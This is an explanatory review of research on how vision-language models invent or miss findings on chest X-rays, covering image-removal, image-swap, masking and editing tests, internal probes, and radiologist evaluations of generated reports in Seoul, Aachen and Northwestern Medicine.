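The simplest test is to leave the image out. Any finding the model then describes must be invented, because there was no image to misread. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. For most models, adding instructions that evaluators commonly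 use raised the rate to 90–100%. The questions covered 20 subjects, many of them outside medicine, so these are not rates for chest X-rays.

The example question also assumes a fracture, which invites the model to invent one. In 200 trials of a more neutral test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but diseases together outnumbered the normal results and refusals. A similar bias toward disease might contribute to the many false findings that Wang and Li counted for Gemini 3 Flash on X-rays with no positive label.

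A correct answer does not prove that a model used the image either. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model (Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters) on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, apparently by using patterns in the questions.

They also found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. That figure is less striking for yes-or-no questions, such as those they took from VQA-RAD, because a model that scores 70% with the images would keep about 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. Still, the audit of four Claude models also used VQA-RAD, so some of the correct answers in its image-only phase may not have depended on the image.

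Report-writing models show similar behavior. In one example from *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026), MAIRA-2, CURE and another region-based model, ChEX, received a completely black image. All three still wrote sentences that CheXbert labeled. Those labels can mark a finding as either absent or present, so the example does not show how much disease the models invented.

These tests show that models can fabricate findings, but not how many of their false findings in ordinary use are fabricated. A model that guesses when the image is missing may still rely on the image when it has one.

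### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a named finding was present. Five systems received the image and the question, and two received only the question. The eighth, a classifier built on the image encoder RAD-DINO, has no language model and uses only the image.

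Without an image, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of them. When a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, every answer either model gave was "no". Removing the X-ray therefore reveals a model's default answer, but that default depends on what, if anything, replaces the X-ray.

Swapping in another patient's X-ray is more informative because the model still receives a real one. Lotfinia and colleagues started from the answers that each system got right on the original image and defined three measures:

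- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage that stay the same when the new patient has the same label for the finding.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change when the new patient has the opposite label.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR).

Suppose 54 of 100 correct answers change after an opposite-label swap and 22 change after a same-label swap. The SSP is 54 − 22 = 32. A system that ignores the image scores 0, and so does one whose answers change equally often after either swap. A perfect reader would score 100. The SSP equals the Youden index of the answers to the replacement X-rays.

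| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Balanced accuracy when the image is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text, no image | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier, no language model | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 66.0% |

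Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. This may be specific to the prompt's wording, since the model mostly returned blank answers when the researchers shortened the prompt.

Lotfinia and colleagues emphasize that the four systems that use the image kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. One of the four, the RAD-DINO classifier, kept 40.5%. It has no language model that could have invented those answers, so it must have misread many of the new X-rays. Misreading could therefore explain much of the same behavior in the other three. The swap identifies a system that ignores the image, but it doesn't separate misreading from invention in a system that uses it.

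Ordinary accuracy does not show the difference between these systems. MedGemma-27B-text, which never received an image, scored 55.3% across all questions, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered "yes".

On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, compared with 50.0–73.0% for the eight systems. The four systems that use the image wrongly answered "yes" on 40–49% of the X-rays without the finding, so using the image did not prevent false findings. All of the RAD-DINO classifier's false findings, at least, were perception errors.

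### Covering the diseased region

A more targeted test covers only the part of the X-ray that shows a disease. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) applied it to full reports from eight vision-language models. They used X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR on which annotators had boxed the abnormalities, and they assigned CheXpert labels to each box. They compared the models' reported findings before and after covering particular regions.

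The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. Suppose a patient has an effusion and atelectasis, and the researchers cover the effusion in the image. If the new report still mentions the effusion, the model took a direct shortcut. If the atelectasis disappears from the report even though its region is still visible, the model took a contextual shortcut, because it relied on the effusion to detect the atelectasis.

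Ruffini and colleagues found that shortcut use varied substantially between models and between the two datasets. The models that wrote the best reports on the original images did not necessarily depend most on the marked regions. A high report score therefore doesn't establish that the findings came from the visible disease.

Lotfinia and colleagues also covered marked regions and asked their yes-or-no questions. Their causal grounding rate (CGR) is the percentage of correct answers that change when a black rectangle covers the marked region. Because a rectangle anywhere might disturb a model, they also covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. Irrelevant-mask stability (IS) is the percentage of correct answers that stay the same when this other area is covered. The grounding specificity premium, CGR − (100 − IS), is the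 additional effect of covering the marked region.

| System | CGR | IS | Grounding specificity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 84.7 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 90.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 86.5 | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 97.2 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Most correct answers stayed the same when a rectangle covered part of the image, but that doesn't make them fabrications. The RAD-DINO classifier can only use the image, and it still kept about 94% of its correct answers. Two radiologists took the same test on 100 cases and were told to judge from the rest of the image if the rectangle covered the important part. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%, while the three multimodal systems that use the image changed 20.5–27.7% on the same cases.

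Fabrication is only one of several reasons a report may still mention a finding after part of the X-ray is covered. The rectangle may leave signs of the disease visible. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologists who marked the X-rays had drawn more than one box for the finding, and the researchers covered only one. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of the boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, and the other judged that only 47 did.

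The model may also infer the hidden disease from a related one. If a rectangle covers the edema but leaves an enlarged heart visible, the model may report edema because the two often occur together. That is a reasonable guess for the original patient, but it would be a false finding in someone with an enlarged heart and clear lungs.

Finally, ordinary X-rays don't have black rectangles on them, so the model may fall back on a default answer or mistake the rectangle for an abnormality. For edema, covering the comparison area changed between a third and 58% of the correct answers from the three multimodal systems. The rectangle's unfamiliarity could explain some of those changes, but edema often affects both lungs, so the comparison rectangle probably also covered real evidence.

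A more basic problem with using this test on false findings is that annotators mark diseases that are present, so an invented effusion has no region to cover. Researchers can instead cover every sign of a real effusion and see whether the model still reports one. If it does, that finding has no visual support, but the result shows only how the model behaves on an altered image.

The systems' confidence doesn't help to identify unsupported answers. Gemma-4-26B's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the rectangle covered the marked region and 99.7% for those that didn't change. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the averages were 82.3% and 93.5%. Expert judgment was also unreliable in a small test, in which two radiologists classified the likely cause of 22 answers, 21 of them wrong, and chose the same category for only 7.

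### Editing the disease out

Researchers can avoid the black rectangle by using an image generator to replace the disease with normal-looking tissue. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with the editing model RadEdit. They asked six open models whether X-rays showed abnormalities that annotators had marked, so the correct answer was always "yes". They counted a correct answer as grounded if it changed when RadEdit removed the abnormality and stayed the same after two edits to the rest of the image.

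The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly without written reasoning, and what share of those correct answers were grounded. The shares are calculated from the published percentages. ImaGenome is a set of annotations for MIMIC-CXR images.

| Model | Correct on ImaGenome | Grounded share | Correct on PadChest-GR | Grounded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 58% | 34% | 56% | 13% |
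| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 66% | 24% | 68% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41% | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77% | 9% | 65% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85% | 4% | 48% | 6% |

Gemma-3-4B had the highest accuracy on ImaGenome and the lowest grounded share, as expected of a model that often answers "yes" regardless of the image. These shares probably underestimate how often the models used the image, because an answer fails the test if RadEdit leaves traces of the disease or if the model also uses valid evidence outside the box.

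MedGemma-1.5-4B's grounded share on ImaGenome (24%) is roughly similar to its CGR of 33.5, although the questions and criteria differed. The black rectangles are therefore unlikely to be the main reason so many answers survived.

Asking a model to point to its evidence was much less reliable. Xiong and colleagues prompted the models to box their evidence in the cases where editing had shown that the marked region mattered. The average overlap with that region was only 8.2% on ImaGenome and 7.6% on PadChest-GR. Their own method, MedFocus, covers anatomical regions one at a time and selects the one that, when covered, most reduces the probability of the original answer. This raised the overlap to 54.3% and 33.0%, respectively. For these general-purpose and medical models, changing the image gives better evidence of what the model used than asking it to cite a region.

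Covering a region that a system chose for itself can also have a modest effect. When Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a chest X-ray agent in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, its Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, worsened by 0.029. The agent's best score in the main experiment was 0.403, so most of its performance apparently didn't depend on the chosen region.

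### Reading a finding from internal activity

Changing the image shows whether a model's answer depends on it, but not where inside the model an error arises. For that, researchers can use a linear probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal activity. As the model processes an X-ray and a question, each layer produces a vector of numbers, *h*. The probe estimates the probability of a finding as

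*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*)),

where researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to X-rays with known labels. They then test the probe on other patients. The vision-language model itself stays unchanged.

The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

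In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa used probes in a November 2026 audit of five open models. They asked 6,048 questions about seven findings in ChestX-ray14, a public collection whose labels come from radiology reports. Each finding was present in 432 images and absent from 432 others. They repeated the pneumothorax test on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax.

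The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to 98.6% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the detailed analysis. The table shows the other four models' recall for pneumothorax and the AUC of a probe on each model's last layer.

| Model | Recall, ChestX-ray14 | Recall, SIIM-ACR | Probe AUC, ChestX-ray14 | Probe AUC, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67.1% | 86.1% | 0.786 | 0.851 |
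| MedGemma-4B | 37.7% | 47.0% | 0.819 | 0.891 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.545 | 0.716 |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed every pneumothorax in both collections, including the 144 largest in SIIM-ACR. Nothing in their explanations suggested a problem. On one X-ray with a pneumothorax, HuatuoGPT-Vision wrote that the lungs were well expanded, with no air outside them, which a doctor could easily take for a careful reading.

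Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simple explanations. Qwen2.5-VL still missed every pneumothorax under four prompts and in a sample of 100 images at full resolution. HuatuoGPT-Vision detected 6.2% of pneumothoraces when told to answer in one word, but that prompt raised its recall for nodules to 79.2%. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger detected only 4.4% of pneumothoraces.

Yet the probes partly distinguished the positive X-rays from the negative ones. Some information about the pneumothorax must therefore have passed through the image encoder and reached the last layer of the language model. The failure occurred at least partly after image encoding, so replacing only the encoder might not fix it.

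Qwen2.5-VL's answers suggest the same thing. Its average probability of "yes" on positive images was only 2.6%, but that was slightly higher than on negative images (AUC 0.586). Some of the information reached the output but was never enough to change the answer.

The internal signal was also weaker in the failing models. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so their probes are directly comparable. Lingshu's had the higher AUC on both collections. In Qwen2.5-VL, pneumothorax was easiest to decode in the first layer and became harder to decode toward the output, while in Lingshu it was easiest to decode in the late layers.

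The probes may have detected something other than the pneumothorax. Many positive patients in ChestX-ray14 had a chest drain, a tube doctors insert to remove the air. On the 92 positive images without a visible drain, the AUC fell to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.411 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, slightly worse than chance.

Kale and Bajwa regard SIIM-ACR as decisive because its outlines confirm that the pneumothorax was still there. But an outline does not rule out a drain in the same image, so drains could also have helped the probes on SIIM-ACR. Kale and Bajwa also removed the direction associated with drains from the internal vectors, which changed the AUC by at most 0.067. This suggests that drains were not the whole explanation, though repeating the SIIM-ACR test on images without drains would be more convincing.

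This audit concerned missed findings, but probes could also help with false ones. Suppose a model reports an effusion that is not there. If a probe also detects an effusion, the model probably misread the image. If the probe gives a low probability, the model may have added the finding while writing. The probe's output would serve as a rough substitute for the missing evidence record.

### Information that is present but unused

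A probe can show that information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that information may be easy to decode from a late layer and still have no effect on the answer. Information may also affect the answer before a linear probe can easily detect it, so a negative probe result does not rule out that the model uses the information.

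Kale and Bajwa acknowledge this limit, but they also conclude that the models suppress the finding at the output. The probes can't establish suppression, because the information might be in a form that the language model never learned to use.

A stronger test would change the internal activity by pushing the vectors in the direction that the probe associates with pneumothorax, then check whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes" on positive images but stays "no" on negative ones. Kale and Bajwa leave this kind of intervention to future work. It is feasible in principle, since Lotfinia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which removing LLaVA's internal vectors for an object lowered the model's accuracy at identifying that object by more than 70%.

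### A general method for attributing errors

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, combine behavioral tests with probes to sort errors by where they arise. They have not tested the method on X-rays. Their 6,979 questions are about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. To answer where a pictured insect comes from, for example, a model has to recognize the insect and recall a fact about it.

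They put each question through up to three checks:

1. Does the model recognize the subject? It has to say "yes" to the correct name and "no" to three wrong ones. If it fails, the subject is unknown to the model. If it passes on a clear image but fails after the researchers degrade it, they attribute the failure to poor visual evidence.
2. If the model recognizes the subject, does it answer the original question correctly?
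3. If not, does it succeed when the question names the subject? If so, the model knew the fact but could not recall it from the image. Otherwise, the fact is unknown to the model.

Vo and colleagues then trained probes on four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, to predict these outcomes before the model generated any text. Internal activity at the image's position in the input best predicted recognition, while activity at the end of the prompt better predicted whether the answer would be correct. The probes were poor at separating facts the model had learned but could not retrieve from facts it had never learned. Even so, using the predictions to choose a remedy, such as repairing the image or naming the subject, raised accuracy by 31–39 percentage points.

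The third check resembles giving a report writer the correct findings, so the approach could carry over to X-rays with some changes. The three wrong names would have to be conditions that the patient definitely doesn't have, since one X-ray can show several conditions. The recognition check would also classify Qwen2.5-VL's missed pneumothoraces as failures to recognize the condition, even though a probe found some trace of it inside the model. The method only sorts wrong answers to questions, so it has no category for a finding that a model adds to a report unprompted.

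## What radiologists find when they rate generated reports

Radiologists can mark errors in a generated report by comparing it with the X-ray, without relying on a reference report. The error rates they find still depend on which errors the researchers ask them to count.

### The Seoul emergency-department study

Lim and colleagues compared reports from five models with radiologists' original reports for 478 adults. The patients had come to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025, and each had a chest X-ray and a chest CT on the same day. The models were AIRead 0.2.5 from the Korean company Soombit.ai, Lingshu-7B (2025) from Alibaba, MAIRA-2 (2024) from Microsoft, MedGemma-4B (2025) from Google and MedVersa (2024) from Harvard. For each patient, the models received one frontal X-ray, with no earlier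 image and no information about the patient.

Three thoracic radiologists rated all six reports for each patient while viewing the X-ray. The reports were in random order, and the radiologists did not know the source of each one. They counted only content that could not be inferred from the X-ray as hallucination, such as a reference to a side view, the patient's history, an earlier X-ray or a measurement. False findings affected other scores, including RADPEER, whose worst grade (3b) marks an unacceptable error that is likely to matter clinically. Under this definition, Lingshu hallucinated when it compared one patient's X-ray with an earlier one it had never received, but MedVersa's false report of a pneumothorax in the same patient was not a hallucination.

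| Source | Hallucination | Serious disagreement (3b) | Acceptable with minor edits at most | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 74.3% | 5 words |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 84.5% | 10 words |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 71.4% | 275 words |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 41.1% | 32 words |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 63.7% | 46 words |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 65.6% | 19 words |

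A source that hallucinates less often than another can still draw serious disagreement from raters more often. Lingshu hallucinated less often than MAIRA-2, but raters seriously disagreed with its reports far more often. At least 31% of the ratings of Lingshu's reports recorded a serious disagreement and no hallucination, so removing all the uninferable content would leave most of its errors in place. The original radiologists hallucinated least, but raters seriously disagreed with their reports more often than with AIRead's.

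The study's design kept the radiologists' 0.1% hallucination rate low. Lim and colleagues excluded 19 patients whose original reports contained comparisons and left three patients whose reports contained measurements out of the hallucination count. In the one hallucination they did count, the rater was actually objecting to a false finding. The radiologists' 13.9% may be higher than usual because a nationwide strike by junior doctors increased the workload during part of the study. But some of the radiologists may have seen the CT before they finished the report, which could have lowered the figure.

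MAIRA-2 had the most hallucinations, but the study did not test the grounded reporting that Microsoft built it for. Lim and colleagues ran it without the option that draws boxes and left blank the fields for an earlier X-ray, a side view and clinical information. Bannur and colleagues had already found that MAIRA-2 often writes comparisons when it has nothing to compare. MAIRA-2's hallucination rate in Seoul was 21.0% for patients aged 65 or older and 13.0% for younger ones, possibly because older patients have more of the long-standing findings that radiologists usually describe as "unchanged".

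AIRead is closer to a system that writes from explicit evidence. Its image encoder marks suspicious regions and assigns them to 61 categories of finding, and its language model writes the report from those outputs. This could explain its low hallucination rate, but Lim and colleagues did not test a version without the regions and categories. Soombit.ai also trained AIRead on about 14 million X-rays with reports, far more than the 510,000 examples used to train MAIRA-2.

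The study's two senior authors have a financial interest in AIRead. Lim and colleagues disclose in the preprint that Saehoon Kim is Soombit.ai's chief technical officer, Hyungjin Kim is its medical director, and both own shares. Both helped design the study. Woo Hyeon Lim, who has no ties to the company, controlled the data and analysis and was also one of the three raters. The blinding was probably imperfect, since a rater could easily tell a 275-word MedGemma report from a 10-word one. Korean radiologists write short reports, which may have made AIRead's style more acceptable to them.

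### False findings measured against CT

After the ratings, thoracic radiologists checked each CT for 15 types of abnormality and found 889 abnormalities in total. A labeling program extracted the same types from the reports. The table adds up the published counts for each source. The last column gives the possible range for the share of reports with at least one false finding. The lower figure assumes that the false findings were concentrated in as few reports as possible, and the upper figure assumes that no report had more than one.

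| Source | Correct findings | False findings | Reports with a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 307 | 73 | 7–15% |
| AIRead | 494 | 265 | 19–55% |
| MedGemma | 448 | 422 | 24–88% |
| Lingshu | 157 | 319 | 32–67% |
| MedVersa | 286 | 148 | 11–31% |
| MAIRA-2 | 297 | 159 | 12–33% |

MAIRA-2 had the most hallucinations but fewer false findings than AIRead and MedGemma, the two models with the fewest hallucinations. A hospital that chose a model by its hallucination rate alone could therefore end up with more false findings.

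AIRead probably had few serious disagreements despite its many false findings because it also reported about 60% more of the real abnormalities than the original radiologists did. An enlarged heart accounted for 89 of its 265 false findings. The raters, who judged from the X-ray, may have accepted many of these, since half of the X-rays were taken from front to back, which magnifies the heart. CT is also a strict standard for missed findings, because it shows small nodules and early emphysema that an X-ray may not.

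Neither the ratings nor the CT can show whether a false finding was a misread shadow or an invention. AIRead's developers could investigate further by comparing each false finding with the regions and categories that the encoder passed to the language model.

### How far the raters agreed

The three raters agreed much better about hallucinations than about serious errors. The usual measure is Fleiss' kappa,

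κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is the share of rater pairs that agreed and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. For serious disagreement, all three raters gave the same verdict on 69.0% of the reports. When three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees, so *P* is 0.690 + 0.310/3 = 0.793. The raters gave grade 3b in 21.6% of all ratings, so *P*ₑ is 0.216² + 0.784² = 0.661, and kappa comes to about 0.39.

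| Judgment | All three agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a hallucination | 92.9% | 0.671 |
| Serious disagreement | 69.0% | 0.389 |
| Acceptable with minor edits at most | 61.1% | 0.415 |
| Clear language | 49.2% | −0.097 |

The difference makes sense because a rater can tell from the text alone that a report refers to a missing X-ray for comparison, but has to interpret the image to decide whether a reported opacity is real and whether it matters.

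Low agreement also makes some of the averages less certain. The raters disagreed on 67 of AIRead's reports, and each of those must have received at least one of AIRead's 76 ratings of 3b. That leaves at most nine ratings, so no more than three reports can have received a 3b from all three raters. By the same calculation, at least 82 of Lingshu's reports received a 3b from all three. MedGemma's hallucination rate of 5.4% is also uncertain. At most seven of its reports contained something that all three raters called a hallucination, compared with at least 53 of MAIRA-2's.

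### Why another study found hallucinations in most answers

Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) found a far higher rate in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a study from Aachen, Germany. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they tested seven models on 60 X-rays of various parts of the body, 60 CT images and 60 MRI images. Each model saw every image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and symptoms, which gave 2,520 answers. Two radiologists counted an answer as a hallucination if it described a finding that the image did not show or misidentified the body part or type of scan.

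By this definition, 74.4% of the answers contained a hallucination, and nearly all of these were false findings. The rate was 73.9% for X-rays alone. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest overall rate (51.7%) and Perplexity AI the highest (82.8%).

Differences in definition explain a large part of the gap with the Seoul results. If Lim and colleagues had counted false findings instead of uninferable content, the CT results suggest that the rate would have risen from 0.3% to at least 19% for AIRead, from 5.4% to at least 24% for MedGemma, and from 11.0% to at least 32% for Lingshu. MAIRA-2's rate might have fallen, since the CT results are consistent with anything from 12% to 33%.

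The rest of the gap comes from the models and the task. The two studies differed in both, so their results can't show how much each contributed. Six of the seven models in the Aachen study were general-purpose, and the choice of model alone changed the rate by up to 31 percentage points. Its prompt asked for the most likely diagnosis, not a report, which pushes a model to name a disease. Wang and Li also found very high rates when they asked for possible diagnoses.

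Adding the patient's details to the prompt appeared to reduce hallucinations. The paper reports a fall from 83.5% to 67.4%, but its counts (1,026 and 849 of 1,260) put the first figure at 81.4%. The details may not explain the whole fall, because that prompt also named the type of scan and asked which finding had led to the diagnosis.

The fall also does not mean that the models read the images better. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%, but the models often cited the symptoms as the reason for their diagnosis. A model that predicts pneumonia from a fever and a cough will tend to describe an opacity, and the image will often show one whether or not the model detected it.

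Wrong descriptions could also be convincing. When Gemini 2.0 was given the patient's details, the findings it described fitted its diagnosis in 172 of 180 answers, but 78 answers contained a hallucination. At least 70 answers therefore combined a hallucination with findings that fitted the diagnosis.

### More real findings and more false alarms

Two studies published in the journal *Radiology* in 2025 tested models related to AIRead. In the first, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025), four radiologists rated reports on 2,145 chest X-rays. They would have signed without changes 70.5% of the reports from an early version of AIRead, 73.3% of those written by radiologists, and 29.6% of those from GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model.

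*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), reports how often these raters marked errors. They marked false findings slightly more often in the model's reports (11.3% of ratings) than in the radiologists' reports (9.7%), and the same was true of missed findings (18.5% and 17.8%).

Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues found a larger difference with KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model that combines a classifier with a text generator. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, seven thoracic radiologists accepted 88.4% of its reports and 89.2% of radiologist-written reports with minor edits at most. But among people without an abnormality that needed follow-up, KARA-CXR's reports raised a false alarm in 19.0% of cases and the radiologist-written reports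 in 6.4% (specificities of 81.0% and 93.6%).

KARA-CXR also found more of the real abnormalities, with a sensitivity of 81.2% compared with 59.4%. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) notes that the study covered 1,539 people but left intensive-care patients out of the comparison with radiologists. Two sets of reports can therefore have similar acceptance rates even when one contains three times as many false alarms, perhaps because raters tolerate a cautious extra finding more readily than a missed one.

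### Whether evidence helps readers catch errors

Showing radiologists the tool results behind a draft report may help them notice an effusion that the language model invented, because no tool result will match it. But if a classifier wrongly detected the effusion, its output will seem to confirm the draft, which could make the error more convincing.

The available reader experiments mostly test the draft itself. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes one in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from AIRead. The drafts cut the average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised the radiologists' sensitivity for some findings. For pleural lesions, sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 87.4%, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. Neither result measures how often the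 radiologists accepted a false statement.

In another experiment, five radiologists worked with drafts from KARA-CXR on 756 X-rays. As the experiment went on, reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds and the acceptability of the drafts rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The later cases may have been easier, or the radiologists may have come to trust the drafts more, which would be a concern if they also began to check less.

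These experiments did not compare the same draft with and without its evidence. The review of ARIVE's inspection records came closer to that comparison, but it had only one radiologist, who always saw the records on a second reading. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that a wrong AI suggestion can mislead even experienced readers, but it did not show whether supporting evidence makes this worse.

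The systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni also does not report the effect of displaying evidence. It covered 101 peer-reviewed studies, none rated at low risk of bias, and collected error rates, acceptance, preferences, reporting times and edits. A direct test would put known false findings into drafts and show the evidence to a random half of the readers. Some of the false findings would need to come with matching false evidence and others with no evidence, because the display could have opposite effects on the two.

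### Drafts in clinical use

Only 5 of the 101 studies in that review were prospective or took place in real clinical work. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) published results from live use at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in Chicago. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* covers 11,980 X-ray readings that began with an AI draft between November 2023 and April 2024, and compares them with the same number of earlier readings. About 82% were chest X-rays. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds.

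Northwestern's own model received more information than the Seoul models did, including the patient's most recent earlier X-ray and the reason for the exam, so it had a basis for many of the statements that Lim and colleagues counted as hallucinations.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the final reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, omissions or extraneous content, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in false findings. The reviewers also often disagreed, and all of them gave the same accuracy score to only 64.5% of the chest reports. Radiologists later added a correction or other note to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier reports.

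The reviewers saw only final reports, so if a radiologist deleted an invented effusion from a draft, the results did not count that error. Huang and colleagues explain that radiologists had to attest that they had interpreted the images themselves and corrected the draft as needed. The study therefore measures the combined performance of the model and a radiologist, and it gives no hallucination rate for the drafts.

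The paper does count one kind of false finding. During the last 11 weeks, a program searched the drafts for unexpected, clinically important pneumothoraces without alerting the doctors. It flagged 78 of 97,651 studies, and the radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. The other 22 flags (28%) were false. The program skipped patients with recent chest surgery and drafts that described a small or stable pneumothorax, so it may have missed other false mentions.

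Northwestern's server stored each draft with the final report. For chest X-rays, the typical radiologist made about 31 word changes for every 100 words of draft, but that figure includes both corrections and style changes. Counting the findings that radiologists deleted would give a first estimate of false findings in clinical use, although some of the deleted findings would be true ones that the radiologist considered unimportant.
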